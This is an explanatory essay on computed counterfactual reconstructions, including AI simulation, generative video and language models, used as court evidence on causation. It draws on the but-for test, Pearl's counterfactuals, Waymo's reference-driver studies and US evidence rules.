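# AI reconstructions of what would have happened otherwise, as evidence in court

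## What is a counterfactual reconstruction, and why would a court want one?

A counterfactual reconstruction is a computed account of what would have happened if one stated fact had been different. The simplest examples come from road accidents. A speeding car hits a pedestrian. Nobody disputes the speed or the injury, but the driver's lawyers argue that the pedestrian stepped out so late that a car at the legal speed would also have hit him. The court must decide whether the slower car would have stopped in time. An engineer can calculate an answer from the distances, the road surface and an assumed reaction time. Software can now do this calculation too, and turn the result into a film that looks much like dashcam footage of the slower car.

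*What If the Speed Had Been Less?* (2020), a paper for automotive engineers, notes that reconstructionists (experts who work out how a crash happened) often have to calculate whether a collision would still have occurred at a different speed, such as the speed limit.

A driver's liability can depend on what would have happened at a lower speed, whether or not he broke the speed limit. In a 2024 English case, a lorry driver approached a turn at about 35 mph, which was over the limit, slowed to 11 or 12 mph as he turned, and hit a child who had run into the road. Keoghs, the law firm that defended the case, reports in *Context is everything* (2024) that the child's injuries were life-changing. According to Road Traffic Accident Law's *Atkinson v Kennedy*, the judge held that the outcome would have been the same at a lower speed, and the driver was not liable. Fieldings Porter's *Driving within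 speed limit may still be too fast* describes another English case, in which a driver was doing 20 mph in a 30 mph zone when a woman ran out in front of him late on a Saturday night. The court found him at fault because a safe speed was no more than 15 mph with crowds leaving the pubs, and reconstruction evidence established that there would have been no collision at that speed.

### The but-for test

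Courts settle these questions with the but-for test, under which conduct caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. In *Clements v. Clements* (2012), the Supreme Court of Canada explained that the injured person must show, on a balance of probabilities, that the defendant's negligence was necessary to bring about the injury. The court called this a factual inquiry. But no witness, camera or skid mark can show what would have happened without the negligence, so every court that applies the test has to reason about events that never occurred, even when no one uses a computer.

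*Clements* itself was hard to reconstruct. A man was riding a motorcycle in wet weather with his wife behind him. The bike was overloaded by about 100 pounds, and he sped up to at least 120 km/h in a 100 km/h zone to pass a car. A nail then fell out of the rear tyre, which deflated, and the bike began to wobble. It crashed, and his wife suffered a severe brain injury. His expert testified that the accident would have happened even without the speed and the extra weight. The trial judge did not accept that, but he did not think the wife could prove the opposite either. *Clements (Litigation Guardian of) v Clements* (2012), a York University commentary on the case, says that reconstruction modelling gave no conclusive answer on whether a slower, lighter motorcycle would have recovered from the wobble. The judge therefore dropped the but-for test and held the husband liable for materially contributing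 to the risk.

The Supreme Court ordered a new trial, over two dissents. The majority held that the trial judge was wrong to insist on scientific reconstruction, since a judge may infer causation from ordinary evidence and common sense. The defendant may then respond with evidence that the accident would have happened anyway. The exception the trial judge used is narrow and applies mostly to cases like that of two hunters who fired at almost the same moment and hit a third man, where one of them had clearly caused the injury but nobody could tell which. A counterfactual reconstruction is therefore optional in Canada, and it is probably most useful to the side whose case seems contrary to common sense.

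American courts also require that a cause be one that warrants liability, and a reconstruction can satisfy the but-for test without showing this. In *Channel v. Mills* (1995), a case before the Washington Court of Appeals, a driver had entered a junction at 51 mph in a 35 mph zone and struck another car broadside, killing a passenger. The jury found that he had the green light. The injured family had wanted to argue that his speed was still a cause, and their expert was ready to testify that at 35 mph the two cars would have cleared each other without any braking. The appeal judges accepted that this could satisfy the but-for test, but held the testimony irrelevant because speed does not warrant liability when it merely brings two cars to the same spot at the same moment. They pointed out that the driver would also have missed the other car at 10, 15, 85 or 110 mph. The family needed to show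 that a driver at 35 mph could have braked or swerved after he had reason to notice the danger, but on their own expert's figures he would have travelled 90 of the 94 feet available before he could react.

A film of that junction with the car at 35 mph would have shown a near miss. The film would have been correct on the expert's numbers, and jurors would naturally have taken it as proof that speeding caused the death, but it would have proved nothing relevant under Washington law.

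The same test applies beyond vehicle accidents. A patient who sues a surgeon has to show that competent treatment would have led to a better result. The Canadian Supreme Court described an earlier case in which a woman lost the sight of one eye after a cataract operation, and neither side's expert could say what had destroyed the optic nerve, or when. She won on a common-sense application of the but-for test. When a manufacturer has failed to warn of a danger, the court asks whether the user would have heeded a warning. A claim for lost profits needs an estimate of what the business would have earned. In one English judgment, the parties agreed that lost profit is normally the measure of loss for a professional driver who is without his vehicle. Cartel cases require an estimate of the price that customers would have paid without the cartel. Physics helps a great deal in working out how a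 car would have braked, but only a little in working out how a patient would have fared, and hardly at all in working out whether a customer would have read a label.

### What happened, and what would have happened

A factual reconstruction is a computed account of what happened, which an expert infers from traces, recordings and testimony. A counterfactual reconstruction starts from that account, but the expert alters one thing, the changed condition, and holds the rest fixed as it was in the real world.

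The High Court's *Stewart v Glaze* (2009) shows how much uncertainty can carry over from the first stage to the second. Shortly after two in the morning, a man at a bus stop in Manchester got up without warning in the middle of a conversation and went into the road, where a BMW hit him. Both sides called reconstruction experts, who agreed that the impact was about 1.7 metres from the kerb. One estimated the car's speed at 29 to 35 mph and the other at 22 to 40, and they settled on 31.5 mph as a working average. They could not agree whether the man was standing still when the car hit him. The judge decided that point mostly on the evidence of the driver and the victim's friend, and found that the man had been running, which left the driver a little over a second at most to react.

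On the counterfactual question of whether the driver could have stopped, the experts largely agreed on the arithmetic but disagreed about when the simulated driver should begin to brake. The claimant's expert assumed he would brake when the bus stop came into view or just after, and the defendant's expert rejected that assumption. No measurement could settle this, because the answer depends on what a reasonable driver would do on seeing two people at a bus stop, which is for the court to judge. The judge held that there was no reason to brake until the man stepped off the kerb. The claimant also argued that a slower impact would have done less damage to his head. This is a second counterfactual within the first, and the judge thought that proving it would usually require a doctor's evidence if the hypothetical impact was faster than about 10 mph.

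A deeper difference between the two kinds of reconstruction is that a counterfactual one can never be checked against a recording of what it shows, however good the program is. If a security-camera recording of the Manchester accident had turned up, anyone could have compared it with the experts' account of the speed and the man's path, but there could be no recording of the same BMW braking two seconds earlier. Engineers can still test the program on staged crashes and on other collisions whose outcomes they have measured. This is called validation, and good results are a reason to trust the method.

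For that reason, a probability is a more honest answer than a plain yes or no. In *Using Bayesian Networks to Identify the Causal Effect of Speeding*, Davis (2001) calculated the probability of necessity for each of a set of collisions between vehicles and pedestrians. This is the probability that the collision would not have happened without the speeding, given that the driver was speeding and the collision did happen. General statistics on speed and accident rates don't give this probability for a single crash. Davis notes that calculating it normally requires prior knowledge of the mechanism, which is often available for traffic accidents. A probability is hard to convey in a film, because in any one film the car either stops or it doesn't.

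### Animation and simulation

A film of the same slower car can be either an animation or a simulation, and the two can look identical. An animation illustrates a conclusion a witness has already reached. A simulation is a program that computes the outcome on the screen from inputs such as speeds, masses, friction and positions. With a simulation, "the computer itself is the expert," as Bourn and Webster (2020) write in *The Use of Computer-Generated Animations and Simulations at Trial*.

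American courts treat animations and simulations differently. They generally consider an animation an illustrative aid, which helps to explain evidence but is not evidence itself, so it depends on the testimony of the witness. A simulation is substantive evidence, from which jurors may directly infer a disputed fact. Bourn and Webster explain that the party offering a simulation generally has to meet the standard for scientific evidence.

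The distinction between animations and simulations matters more for counterfactuals. If an expert animates a real crash, jurors can compare the animation with eyewitness testimony. Nobody witnessed the crash at the legal speed, so an animation of it rests only on the expert's opinion, and a simulation rests only on the program and the data entered into it.

### Where AI comes in

Accident reconstruction is already a common example of useful AI in the courtroom. *AI evidence in jury trials* (Runyon, 2025) reports that a panel of judges and scholars thought AI could strengthen expert testimony on accident reconstruction and help jurors follow it, if the methods are transparent. The term "accident reconstruction" covers several rather different tasks.

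Simulating a crash requires knowing where the cars and people were, and trained software can estimate their positions and speeds from a few seconds of video. This is part of the factual stage, so investigators can check these estimates against skid marks, damage and vehicle data. The counterfactual stage requires predicting how people would have reacted. The experts in the Manchester case gave normal reaction times from half a second to more than a second, and stressed that such figures do not apply to everyone. Instead of using a single reaction time, a learned model, which is trained on data rather than built from handwritten equations, can predict when a driver would brake or swerve, and perhaps what the pedestrian would do as the slower car approached. Other software can render the result as realistic film, which makes it easier to watch but doesn't make it more likely to be true.

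The most ambitious use is to model what a particular person would have chosen, such as whether a patient would have refused an operation if the surgeon had mentioned the risk, or whether a worker would have put on a mask. A program can produce a fluent answer, but it can't calculate the choice from laws of motion, and the person never faced the situation the program describes.

Grossman and Grimm (2025), in *Judicial Approaches to Acknowledged and Unacknowledged AI-Generated Evidence*, call an item acknowledged AI-generated evidence when both sides agree that AI produced or altered it. The parties then dispute whether the tool is valid (it measures or predicts what its makers intend) and reliable (it does so consistently in similar circumstances). With a suspected deepfake, they instead dispute the item's authenticity, because one party presents it as a genuine recording and the other calls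 it a fabrication.

### Judge, jury and the burden of proof

The party that offers an item of evidence is its proponent, and the other side is the opponent. In a jury trial, the judge decides whether the jurors may see the item, and the jurors decide how much to believe it. In the Manchester and motorcycle cases, a judge sat without a jury and made both decisions.

A civil claimant must prove that each necessary fact is more likely true than not, a standard that English and Canadian lawyers call the balance of probabilities and Americans call the preponderance of the evidence. A criminal prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Suppose a court fully accepts a reconstruction showing a 70 per cent chance that the slower car would have stopped. That is enough to establish causation in a lawsuit, but the same calculation should not be enough to convict the driver of causing a death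 by speeding.

English judges have controlled reconstruction experts partly by limiting the subjects they can cover. The National Archives' *Richardson v Butcher* lists the subjects one such order allowed, including how fast children run, drivers' reaction times, braking distances and visibility in dipped headlights. The judge decides whether a driver should have braked sooner, and the judge in *Stewart* warned against turning expert evidence into a formula that measures a driver's conduct with mathematical precision.

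In the United States, the main control is a reliability test that the judge applies to an expert's methods before the jury hears the expert's evidence. The older version, which comes from *Frye v. United States* (1923) and is still used in some states, requires a new scientific method to be generally accepted among the relevant scientists. Grossman and Grimm describe how a Washington judge used it in 2024 to exclude an AI-enhanced video of a shooting, after the defence's own expert admitted that he did not know how the AI had been trained.

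Federal courts and many state courts follow *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993) instead. Under *Daubert*, general acceptance is only one factor. The judge also considers whether anyone has tested the method or could test it, whether it has been peer reviewed and published, its known or potential error rate, and whether standards control its use. No single factor is decisive.

*Rule 702* (2023) of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the proponent of expert testimony to show the judge that, more likely than not, the expert's knowledge will help the jury, the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data, it is the product of reliable principles and methods, and the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case. The 2023 amendment spelled out this burden of proof because, according to the rule's drafting committee, many courts had wrongly left jurors to decide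 whether the expert had a sufficient factual basis and had applied the method reliably.

An American civil trial therefore applies the "more likely than not" standard twice. The judge uses it to decide whether the method is reliable enough for the jury to hear, and the jury later uses it to decide whether the slower car would have stopped. According to the committee notes, reliability is a lower standard than correctness, so a judge can admit a reconstruction that is wrong, and two experts with opposite conclusions may both testify. Under the notes, an expert may also rely on hypothetical facts that the evidence supports, so an opponent cannot keep out a counterfactual reconstruction merely because it contains a hypothesis.

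Error rate is the *Daubert* factor that fits these reconstructions worst. Counting a method's errors requires right answers to check it against, and there is none for the collision before the court. The proponent can only offer error rates from other collisions and argue that this one is similar enough.

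## How does software compute what would have happened?

To compute what a slower car would have done, an expert first reconstructs the scene from the physical evidence. The expert then infers what nobody recorded, such as how quickly the driver reacted, and experts have the most room to disagree about these inferences. Finally, the expert changes only the car's speed, runs the model forward and renders the result as pictures.

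### From the road to the film

The Royal Society's *Forensic collision investigation* (2022), a guide for British judges, describes the evidence used to reconstruct a collision. Investigators measure tyre marks, debris, vehicle damage and where a pedestrian came to rest, and a surveying instrument can locate each point to within about 20 millimetres. Many cars also have an event data recorder, which saves a few tenths of a second to several seconds of speed and braking data when triggered by a device such as an airbag sensor.

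Video helps, but it can be misleading. Security recorders often keep only some of the frames, and not always at regular intervals, so an analyst has to establish the time between frames before calculating a speed. The speed printed on dashcam footage usually comes from satellite positioning and lags a second or more behind the picture. At 40 mph, a car travels about 18 metres in one second. A lit brake light doesn't prove that the driver braked, because a modern car may have braked by itself.

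The expert works backwards from the physical evidence to the missing quantities. The length of a skid mark gives the speed at which the skid began, but only if the expert knows how hard the car was braking, because a fast car on a grippy road can leave the same mark as a slower car on a smooth one. With a simulation, the expert guesses the starting speeds and positions, runs the program, compares the predicted tyre marks and resting places with the real ones, and adjusts the guesses until they match. The Royal Society warns that a user who doesn't understand the physics may get a match by setting some parameter to an unrealistic value, which is hard to detect without close scrutiny. Some programs also offer Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the run many times with inputs drawn at random from stated ranges to show how much the answer depends on them.

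To change the condition, the expert only has to type 30 mph in place of 40. The program then moves the cars and people forward in small time steps, solving the equations of motion at each one. When the car stops or hits something, the calculation ends and the result is rendered as images.

According to the Royal Society, investigators also use animations for "what if" questions. But the animator controls the speed and direction of every object, so an animation can show physically impossible movements.

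### Pearl's three steps

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, worked out a general recipe for questions of this kind, and accident reconstruction fits it closely. Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, starts from a model with background conditions, written U, which come from outside the model. In a crash these would include the grip of the road, the distance at which the pedestrian appeared and the driver's reaction time. Equations then determine everything else, such as how fast the car is going when it reaches the pedestrian. The recipe is:

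1. Abduction: use the evidence to update the probabilities of the background conditions.
2. Action: remove the equation that set the condition in question, and put a fixed value in its place.
3. Prediction: solve the altered model for the outcome, using the updated background conditions.

Recovering the scene and inferring the unseen quantities are both part of abduction. Changing the speed is action, and running the model forward is prediction. Rendering has no place in the scheme. Pearl's formal definition of a counterfactual is short:

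$$Y_x(u) = Y_{M_x}(u)$$

If X had been x in circumstances u, Y would have had the value it takes in the altered model M<sub>x</sub>.

During abduction, the collision is evidence about how late the driver braked. During prediction, the expert can't assume the collision happens, because the question is whether the slower car would still have hit the pedestrian. Pearl illustrates the distinction with two sentences about the Kennedy assassination. Most people accept "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did", which takes Kennedy's death as given. Few accept "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have", which leaves open whether Kennedy would have been killed at all.

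What a court needs from all this is the probability of necessity, which Davis calculated for speeding drivers. Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, write it as follows for a cause X and an outcome Y that both occurred:

$$PN = P(Y_{x'} = \text{false} \mid X = \text{true},\ Y = \text{true})$$

Here x′ means that X is absent. If X is "the driver was driving at 40 instead of 30" and Y is "the car hit the pedestrian", PN is the chance that this car would have missed the pedestrian at 30, which is the but-for test expressed as a number.

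Statistics about other people can be badly misleading about this number, as the same paper shows with an invented lawsuit. Mr A took a drug to relieve his symptoms and died. In an experiment that assigned patients to the drug at random, 16 in 1,000 died with the drug and 14 in 1,000 without it. That suggests the drug caused only 2 of every 16 deaths among those who took it, or 12.5 per cent.

Death rates were different among patients who chose for themselves. Of those who took the drug, 2 in 1,000 died, compared with 28 in 1,000 of those who avoided it. The two groups are the same size, so patients who avoided the drug and died make up 14 in 1,000 of all patients. The same share died without the drug in the experiment. Everyone who would have died without the drug must therefore have avoided it. Mr A, who took it, would have lived without it, so his probability of necessity is 100 per cent.

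Tian and Pearl note that courts have often treated a doubling of risk as the threshold for legal responsibility. They show that this rule is cautious if exposed and unexposed people differ only in their exposure, because PN is then at least 1 − 1/RR, where RR is the ratio of the two risks. But the rule can miss real causes. In the experiment on Mr A's drug, for example, the ratio is only 1.14.

*Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (2025) explains that even a randomised experiment generally gives only an upper and a lower limit for the probability of necessity (PN), unless one adds strong assumptions. For a braking car, the equations of motion can supply those assumptions, but they don't supply the background conditions of the particular crash.

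### A worked example

In an invented example, a car is doing 40 mph (17.9 m/s) in a 30 mph zone when a pedestrian appears 35 metres ahead. The driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, and the car then brakes at 7 m/s².

During the reaction time the car travels 26.8 metres at full speed, which leaves 8.2 metres for braking. With initial speed v, reaction time t, braking a and distance d, the impact speed is

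$$v_{\text{impact}} = \sqrt{v^2 - 2a(d - vt)} \approx 14.3 \text{ m/s}$$

or about 32 mph. At 30 mph (13.4 m/s) the car travels 20.1 metres before the brakes act, and needs another v²/2a = 12.8 metres to stop. The total is about 33 metres, so the car stops 2 metres short.

A car at 30 mph covers the two-metre margin in only 0.15 seconds, so if the driver takes longer than about 1.65 seconds to react, the slower car hits the pedestrian too.

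| Reaction time | Car at 40 mph | Car at 30 mph |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 s | hits at 20 mph | stops 8.7 m short |
| 1.3 s | hits at 28 mph | stops 4.7 m short |
| 1.5 s | hits at 32 mph | stops 2.0 m short |
| 1.65 s | hits at 35 mph | stops with almost nothing to spare |
| 1.8 s | hits at 37 mph | hits at 12 mph |
| 2.0 s | hits at 40 mph, before braking | hits at 18 mph |

The answer therefore depends on a driver's reaction time, which nobody measured. According to the Royal Society, an alert driver in good daylight may take anywhere from 0.5 to 3.5 seconds or more to react, depending on the hazard, and there is no scientific justification for assigning a precise reaction time to a specific situation.

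A better model uses a spread of reaction times. Suppose they follow a lognormal distribution (a bell curve for the logarithm of the time, which gives a longer tail on the slow side) with a median of 1.5 seconds and a log standard deviation of 0.25. About two thirds of drivers then react in 1.2 to 1.9 seconds. The slower car stops if the reaction takes less than 1.65 seconds, so

$$P(\text{stops}) = \Phi\left(\frac{\ln(1.65/1.5)}{0.25}\right) \approx 0.65$$

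where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A Monte Carlo simulation gets to the same place by drawing thousands of reaction times and counting: the car stops in about 65 per cent of runs. Strictly, PN also takes account of the fact that the faster car did hit. That makes no difference here, because to stop from 40 mph a driver would have to react in under 0.7 seconds, and fewer than one in a thousand would.

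Sixty-five per cent is enough for a civil claimant, but the figure is sensitive to the assumed braking rate. If the car could brake at only 6 m/s², the same calculation gives about 49 per cent, and the claimant loses.

So far the calculation has used nothing about this driver except the fact of the collision. If the damage to the car and the distance the pedestrian was thrown also give an impact speed, the expert can read the table from the middle column outwards. An impact at 28 mph means that the driver reacted in 1.3 seconds and would have stopped with nearly 5 metres to spare at 30 mph. An impact at 37 mph means that the driver reacted in 1.8 seconds and would still have hit the pedestrian at the lawful speed, though much more gently. The lawful speed would have prevented the collision only if the actual impact speed was below about 35 mph.

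Abduction uses the evidence about one driver to move the probability from 65 per cent to nearly 100 or nearly 0. The result is so close to certain only because the example treats the distance and the braking as known and the impact speed as exact. If the expert can only narrow the impact speed to between 30 and 37 mph, the probability is about 73 per cent.

The harder the car hit the pedestrian, the stronger the speeding driver's argument that speed made no difference, because a hard impact suggests a slow reaction. But a slow reaction may itself be negligent. In *Indirect Clinical Evidence of Driver Inattention as a Cause of Crashes*, Davis reconstructed four crashes to look for this kind of indirect evidence that drivers had not been paying attention.

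Suppose the expert makes a film using the middle value of every input. It shows the car braking and stopping two metres short of the pedestrian. The film accurately shows one run, but a juror can't tell from it that the car hits the pedestrian in 35 runs out of 100. If reaction times varied much less, with a log standard deviation of 0.05, the car would stop in time in about 97 per cent of runs, but the film would be the same. To show that the car stops in time in only 65 per cent of runs, the expert would need about a hundred films, 35 of which end in a collision.

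### The same calculation on real crashes

The invented case is close to one in Davis's *Bayesian Reconstruction of Traffic Accidents* (2003). An expert named Greatrix estimated that a car was doing 17.8 m/s (about 40 mph) when it began to skid. He assumed a reaction time of 1.33 seconds and deduced that the car was 35.7 metres from the point of collision when the driver noticed the child pedestrian. At 30 mph the driver would have needed only 30.2 metres to stop. The weak point is the reaction time, a representative value from statistics on other drivers.

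In his 2001 paper, Davis replaced such single values with ranges for eight real collisions in which a car braked and hit a pedestrian, all on roads with a 60 km/h limit. He allowed any reaction time from 0.5 to 2.5 seconds, and gave similarly wide ranges to the speed, the distance and the grip of the road. A program then computed which combinations fitted the skid marks, the severity of the injury and the distance the pedestrian was thrown, which he related to impact speed using 55 crash tests with dummies. He then set the speed to 60 km/h, kept the updated values for everything else, and computed how often the car stopped in time.

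The probability of necessity ranged from 0.03 to 0.76, and it was above one half in four of the eight collisions. Davis compared this with two conventional methods that use one value for each input. Both produced definite answers, but they disagreed on whether the lower speed would have prevented three of the collisions or only one. In a crash to which Davis gave a probability of 0.63, the car stops under one method and hits the pedestrian at 11 km/h under the other, and a film of either outcome would be convincing.

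Video can narrow the ranges. *Collective responsibility for freeway rear-ending accidents?* (Davis and Swenson, 2006) used recordings of three motorway crashes to estimate each driver's speed, following distance, reaction time and braking, then applied Pearl's method.

### Four kinds of engine

All the calculations above use physics equations. Commercial crash programs do the same on a larger scale, modelling skidding tyres and a pedestrian made of several dozen jointed segments. A physics engine computes how bodies move, but not when the driver brakes. The expert enters the driver's reaction time, and the resulting film shows the driver reacting after that interval.

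Models of road users trained on recordings of traffic are meant to fill this gap. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) describes a simulator that plays one recorded scene forward many times with different random seeds. This produces a spread of possible outcomes, which a probability of necessity requires. But the model learned that spread from its training data, and it may fit the driver in the case badly. Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, point out that emergencies are often under-represented in such data, which makes it hard to learn from data alone how people avoid collisions.

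The *Bridging* simulator's developers also automatically label each simulated road user's behaviour as reasonable or abnormal, by standards that include safety and obedience to traffic rules, and build a set of preferences from the labels. A model tuned to such preferences may be very good for testing self-driving cars, but its simulated drivers may be too well behaved for a trial about a careless driver.

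Generative video models compute pixels. In one example, *Ctrl-Crash* (2025) starts from the first frame of a real accident in which a red car hits a blue car from behind and spins. From that frame, the model generates a different accident, in which the red car avoids the blue one and turns into the path of the car carrying the camera. This is a "counterfactual crash", the paper's term, only in a loose sense, because the example doesn't specify a single fact that changed. It shows only that a different crash could have followed from the same first frame.

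Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, trace the problem to missing abduction. A driving world model takes the first part of a recording and a new path for the camera car, and generates what the camera would have filmed. The usual procedure gives the model nothing from the rest of the recording, so it may leave out a car that really did pull out of a side street a moment later.

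The researchers tested this in a driving simulator, where they could replay the same world with a different action and film the true counterfactual. For each of 186 cases, they also filmed a version in which the event, such as the car pulling out, never happened. On a scale where 0 matches the film without the event and 1 matches the true counterfactual, two models scored 0.38 and 0.31. Their films were fluent but closer to the version without the event. When the researchers transferred the later frames to the new camera position and let the models fill in only the gaps, the scores rose to 0.70 and 0.67.

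Zhang and colleagues list liability assessment among the situations in which such questions arise. A film that omits the other car would be worse than no film for that purpose, and viewers couldn't tell from looking at it that a car was missing. Their fix is also limited, because the generated part lasts one second and the other vehicles follow a script whatever the camera car does.

Language models answer what-if questions in text. The prompt in *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) gives a model a video of an accident and asks for a what-if question and an answer, each 10 to 20 words long. One sample question is what would happen if the pedestrian had not violated the signal. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) addresses the model as the driver. In one item, the car is going straight at 5.86 m/s, and the model must say whether it could have carried on without steering if a parked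 truck had drifted half a lane towards the centre line. The model must also give the car's position at three half-second intervals. It generates these positions as text, and the laws of motion don't constrain them as they would in a physics engine.

When a language model plays a patient deciding whether to have an operation, it computes a plausible reply for somebody who fits the description in the prompt, and that reply only depicts a decision. Facts about the patient in the prompt may partly accomplish the abduction step. But the action step requires an equation that links the warning to the choice, and nobody can write that equation down or find it inside the model.

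### How the other people in the simulation respond

The calculation in the worked example kept the pedestrian in one spot, but a pedestrian who kept walking might have got clear of the slower car. If the driver takes 1.8 seconds to react, the car at 30 mph reaches the pedestrian about a second later than the car at 40 mph. An adult walking at a typical 1.6 m/s covers 1.6 metres in that second, which is most of the width of a car.

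The simplest approach is to replay what everyone else actually did. Zhang and colleagues defend this for the first second or so, because people need about that long to react. Over longer periods the results become absurd, and *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) describes how Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, dealt with this.

Waymo's test cars had trained operators who sometimes took over the driving, and the company wanted to know what would have happened if they had not. Its program simulated the car's motion and replayed the recorded paths of everyone else. If the paths overlapped, a model of human collision avoidance replaced the recording, and the simulated person braked or swerved after a modelled delay. In the paper's example, a Waymo car would have slowed for a pedestrian near a crossing. In the replay, the vehicle behind might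 run into it because the real driver had no reason to slow down, but the human model lets the simulated driver brake.

These models always give the same response to the same input. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that real people vary, and that this variation can affect whether a simulation ends in contact. They chose the simpler method for transparency, and call the simulations "informative, but not definitive". Waymo's published record covers more than 6.1 million miles and includes 18 real contacts and 29 simulated ones.

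The procedure is also biased toward fewer and milder collisions. It applies the human model only when paths overlap, so the model can remove or soften a collision in the replay but can't add one that would have happened because somebody reacted badly to a near miss.

### Waymo's reference driver and the Chandler crashes

Sometimes the changed condition is the driver. If the complaint is that a driver was drunk or looking at a phone, the court needs to know how a sober and attentive driver would have fared. The simulation therefore has to replace the real driver's reaction time with that of a reference driver, a modelled human with stated attention and reactions.

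Waymo built a model driver called NIEON ("non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict") to judge its own cars against. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2022), in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, describe it as an always-attentive driver "that does not exist in the human population".

NIEON's reaction time varies from case to case. Waymo's researchers mark when another road user starts to do something surprising and when the surprise is complete. A statistical model fitted to recordings of real drivers converts the interval between these moments into a response time. NIEON uses a single estimate from that model rather than a range. It then brakes at up to 8.3 m/s², and the program also simulates swerving left and right while braking.

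Waymo tested it on crashes from an earlier study, *Waymo simulated driving behavior in reconstructed fatal crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021). The study looked at all 107 fatal collisions from 2008 to 2017 in Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo ran a driverless taxi service. An outside engineering firm reconstructed 91 of them without knowing who would use the results or for what. The researchers then excluded some crashes, including those involving large vehicles or on roads with speed limits above 45 mph, which left 72. In simulation, they replaced one driver at a time with Waymo's software.

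The software avoided the collision in all 52 simulations where it replaced the initiator, the road user whose unexpected move led to the crash. Where it replaced the responder, it avoided 32 of 39 collisions and made four less severe. In the other three, another vehicle hit it from behind.

The perfect score for initiators is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers let the software drive as it normally does, within the speed limit and obeying traffic signals, so it did not make the move that had caused the crash. They also had to make assumptions about some disputed facts. When nobody could tell which of two drivers had run a red light, they assumed the Waymo car had not, whichever driver it replaced. That assumption may be reasonable in a safety study, but it would decide the case in a lawsuit.

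The 2022 study added NIEON. It left out the three rear-end crashes, and in 20 of the other 36 responder simulations the Waymo car had avoided trouble without an emergency manoeuvre. In the remaining 16, the Waymo car avoided 12 collisions and NIEON avoided 10. The estimated risk of serious injury was 93 per cent lower with the Waymo car than in the real crashes, and 84 per cent lower with NIEON. In three of its six collisions, NIEON had not begun to brake or swerve before the impact. The results for the Waymo car and NIEON differ by two crashes out of 16, and the study, by Waymo's own researchers, used one reconstruction of each crash and one response time.

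Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge another limitation. NIEON takes over only when the conflict begins, and it starts at the Waymo car's speed. In one Chandler crash, the real driver had been going slightly below the speed limit and the Waymo car was at the limit, so NIEON entered the conflict faster than the human had, and its estimated injury risk was higher than in the real crash. The comparison can show whether an attentive human would have done better from that moment on, but not whether one would already have been driving more slowly. The English driver doing 20 mph past the Saturday-night crowds lost his case on that second question.

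Reference drivers were first applied to old crashes and have since been applied to new ones. After a collision in Santa Monica in 2026, Waymo compared its car with an attentive human driver. Schumann and colleagues, a team from Delft University of Technology and Waymo, built a more ambitious model, a simulated driver that constantly predicts what the other vehicle will do. It adds up its surprise when events differ from its predictions, and makes a new plan when the total crosses a threshold. This one mechanism determines when the driver reacts, whether the driver brakes or steers, and how hard. The team set the model's parameters by hand to fit human behaviour in two kinds of emergency, then tested it on a third with the same settings. The model still assumes that the other vehicle does not respond to what the driver does, which would be a serious defect in a case where both drivers swerved.

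## When do courts admit computer animations and simulations?

An American court can admit a film of the slower car either as an animation, which must fairly depict the expert's testimony, or as a simulation, which must pass the reliability test.

The California Supreme Court set out the tests for both animations and simulations in *People v. Duenas* (2012), a death-penalty appeal. The prosecution had shown jurors an animation of the killing of a sheriff's deputy, based on the combined opinions of prosecution experts. The court upheld its use as an aid to understanding those opinions. An animation must represent the underlying evidence fairly and accurately, and its potential for prejudice must not substantially outweigh its value as evidence. The proponent of a simulation must also show that any new scientific technique behind it is generally accepted.

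*Jensen v. Crete Carrier* (2025), in the federal district court in Utah, is a routine example of a court admitting simulations. A cyclist and his wife sued a trucking company and its driver, and their reconstructionist simulated the accident. The company objected that he had assumed the wrong truck weight and that his figures for how quickly the cyclist could have stopped were unsound. The judge questioned him without the jury present, found his method reliable, and admitted both the simulations and the stopping times. She left the disputed inputs to cross-examination. She also warned him not to comment on the driver's credibility or on whether the driver had chosen properly, because his report had suggested that the driver "chose the worst option possible" among several scenarios.

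The ruling is conventional, but when a judge finds the method reliable and leaves the inputs to be challenged on cross-examination, jurors may have to settle the one number on which the film depends. A different stopping time can reverse the counterfactual answer, as a different reaction time for the driver did in the worked example.

### The rules behind the two routes

Computer animations and simulations both have to pass Federal Rule of Evidence 403, which lets a judge exclude relevant evidence if dangers such as unfair prejudice, confusion or wasted time substantially outweigh its value as proof. The word "substantially" favours admission. Pennsylvania's version of the rule omits it, so evidence is slightly easier to exclude there.

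Rule 107 has governed illustrative aids in federal courts since December 2024. A judge may allow an aid if dangers such as unfair prejudice or misleading the jury do not substantially outweigh its value in helping jurors understand the evidence or an argument. The aid stays out of the jury room unless all parties consent or the judge finds good cause. Where practicable, it must also go into the trial record, so that an appeal court can see what the jurors saw. Before the rule, most courts already kept animations out of deliberations, according to Bourn and Webster, though some allowed them in. Older opinions tend to call these aids "demonstrative evidence", which made it easy to forget that they prove nothing by themselves.

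A proponent must also authenticate an exhibit by producing enough evidence for jurors to find that it is what the proponent claims. Under Rule 901(b)(9), a proponent can authenticate the output of a process or system by describing the process and showing that it produces an accurate result. Requiring accuracy is odd in a rule about authenticity, because a film can be inaccurate and still be what its proponent claims, the output of a certain program on certain inputs.

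The confusion affects court rulings. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, a 2026 essay in the *Texas Law Review*'s online edition, examines 19 federal opinions issued since 2020. Almost all concerned data from devices such as phones, computers and satellite trackers. In a dispute over Google Earth screenshots of a roof, for example, the court relied on an earlier ruling that the proponent would have to establish Google Earth's accuracy, although authenticity required only proof that the screenshots came from Google Earth. The proponent had used Rule 901(b)(9) to authenticate the evidence in only two of the 19 cases.

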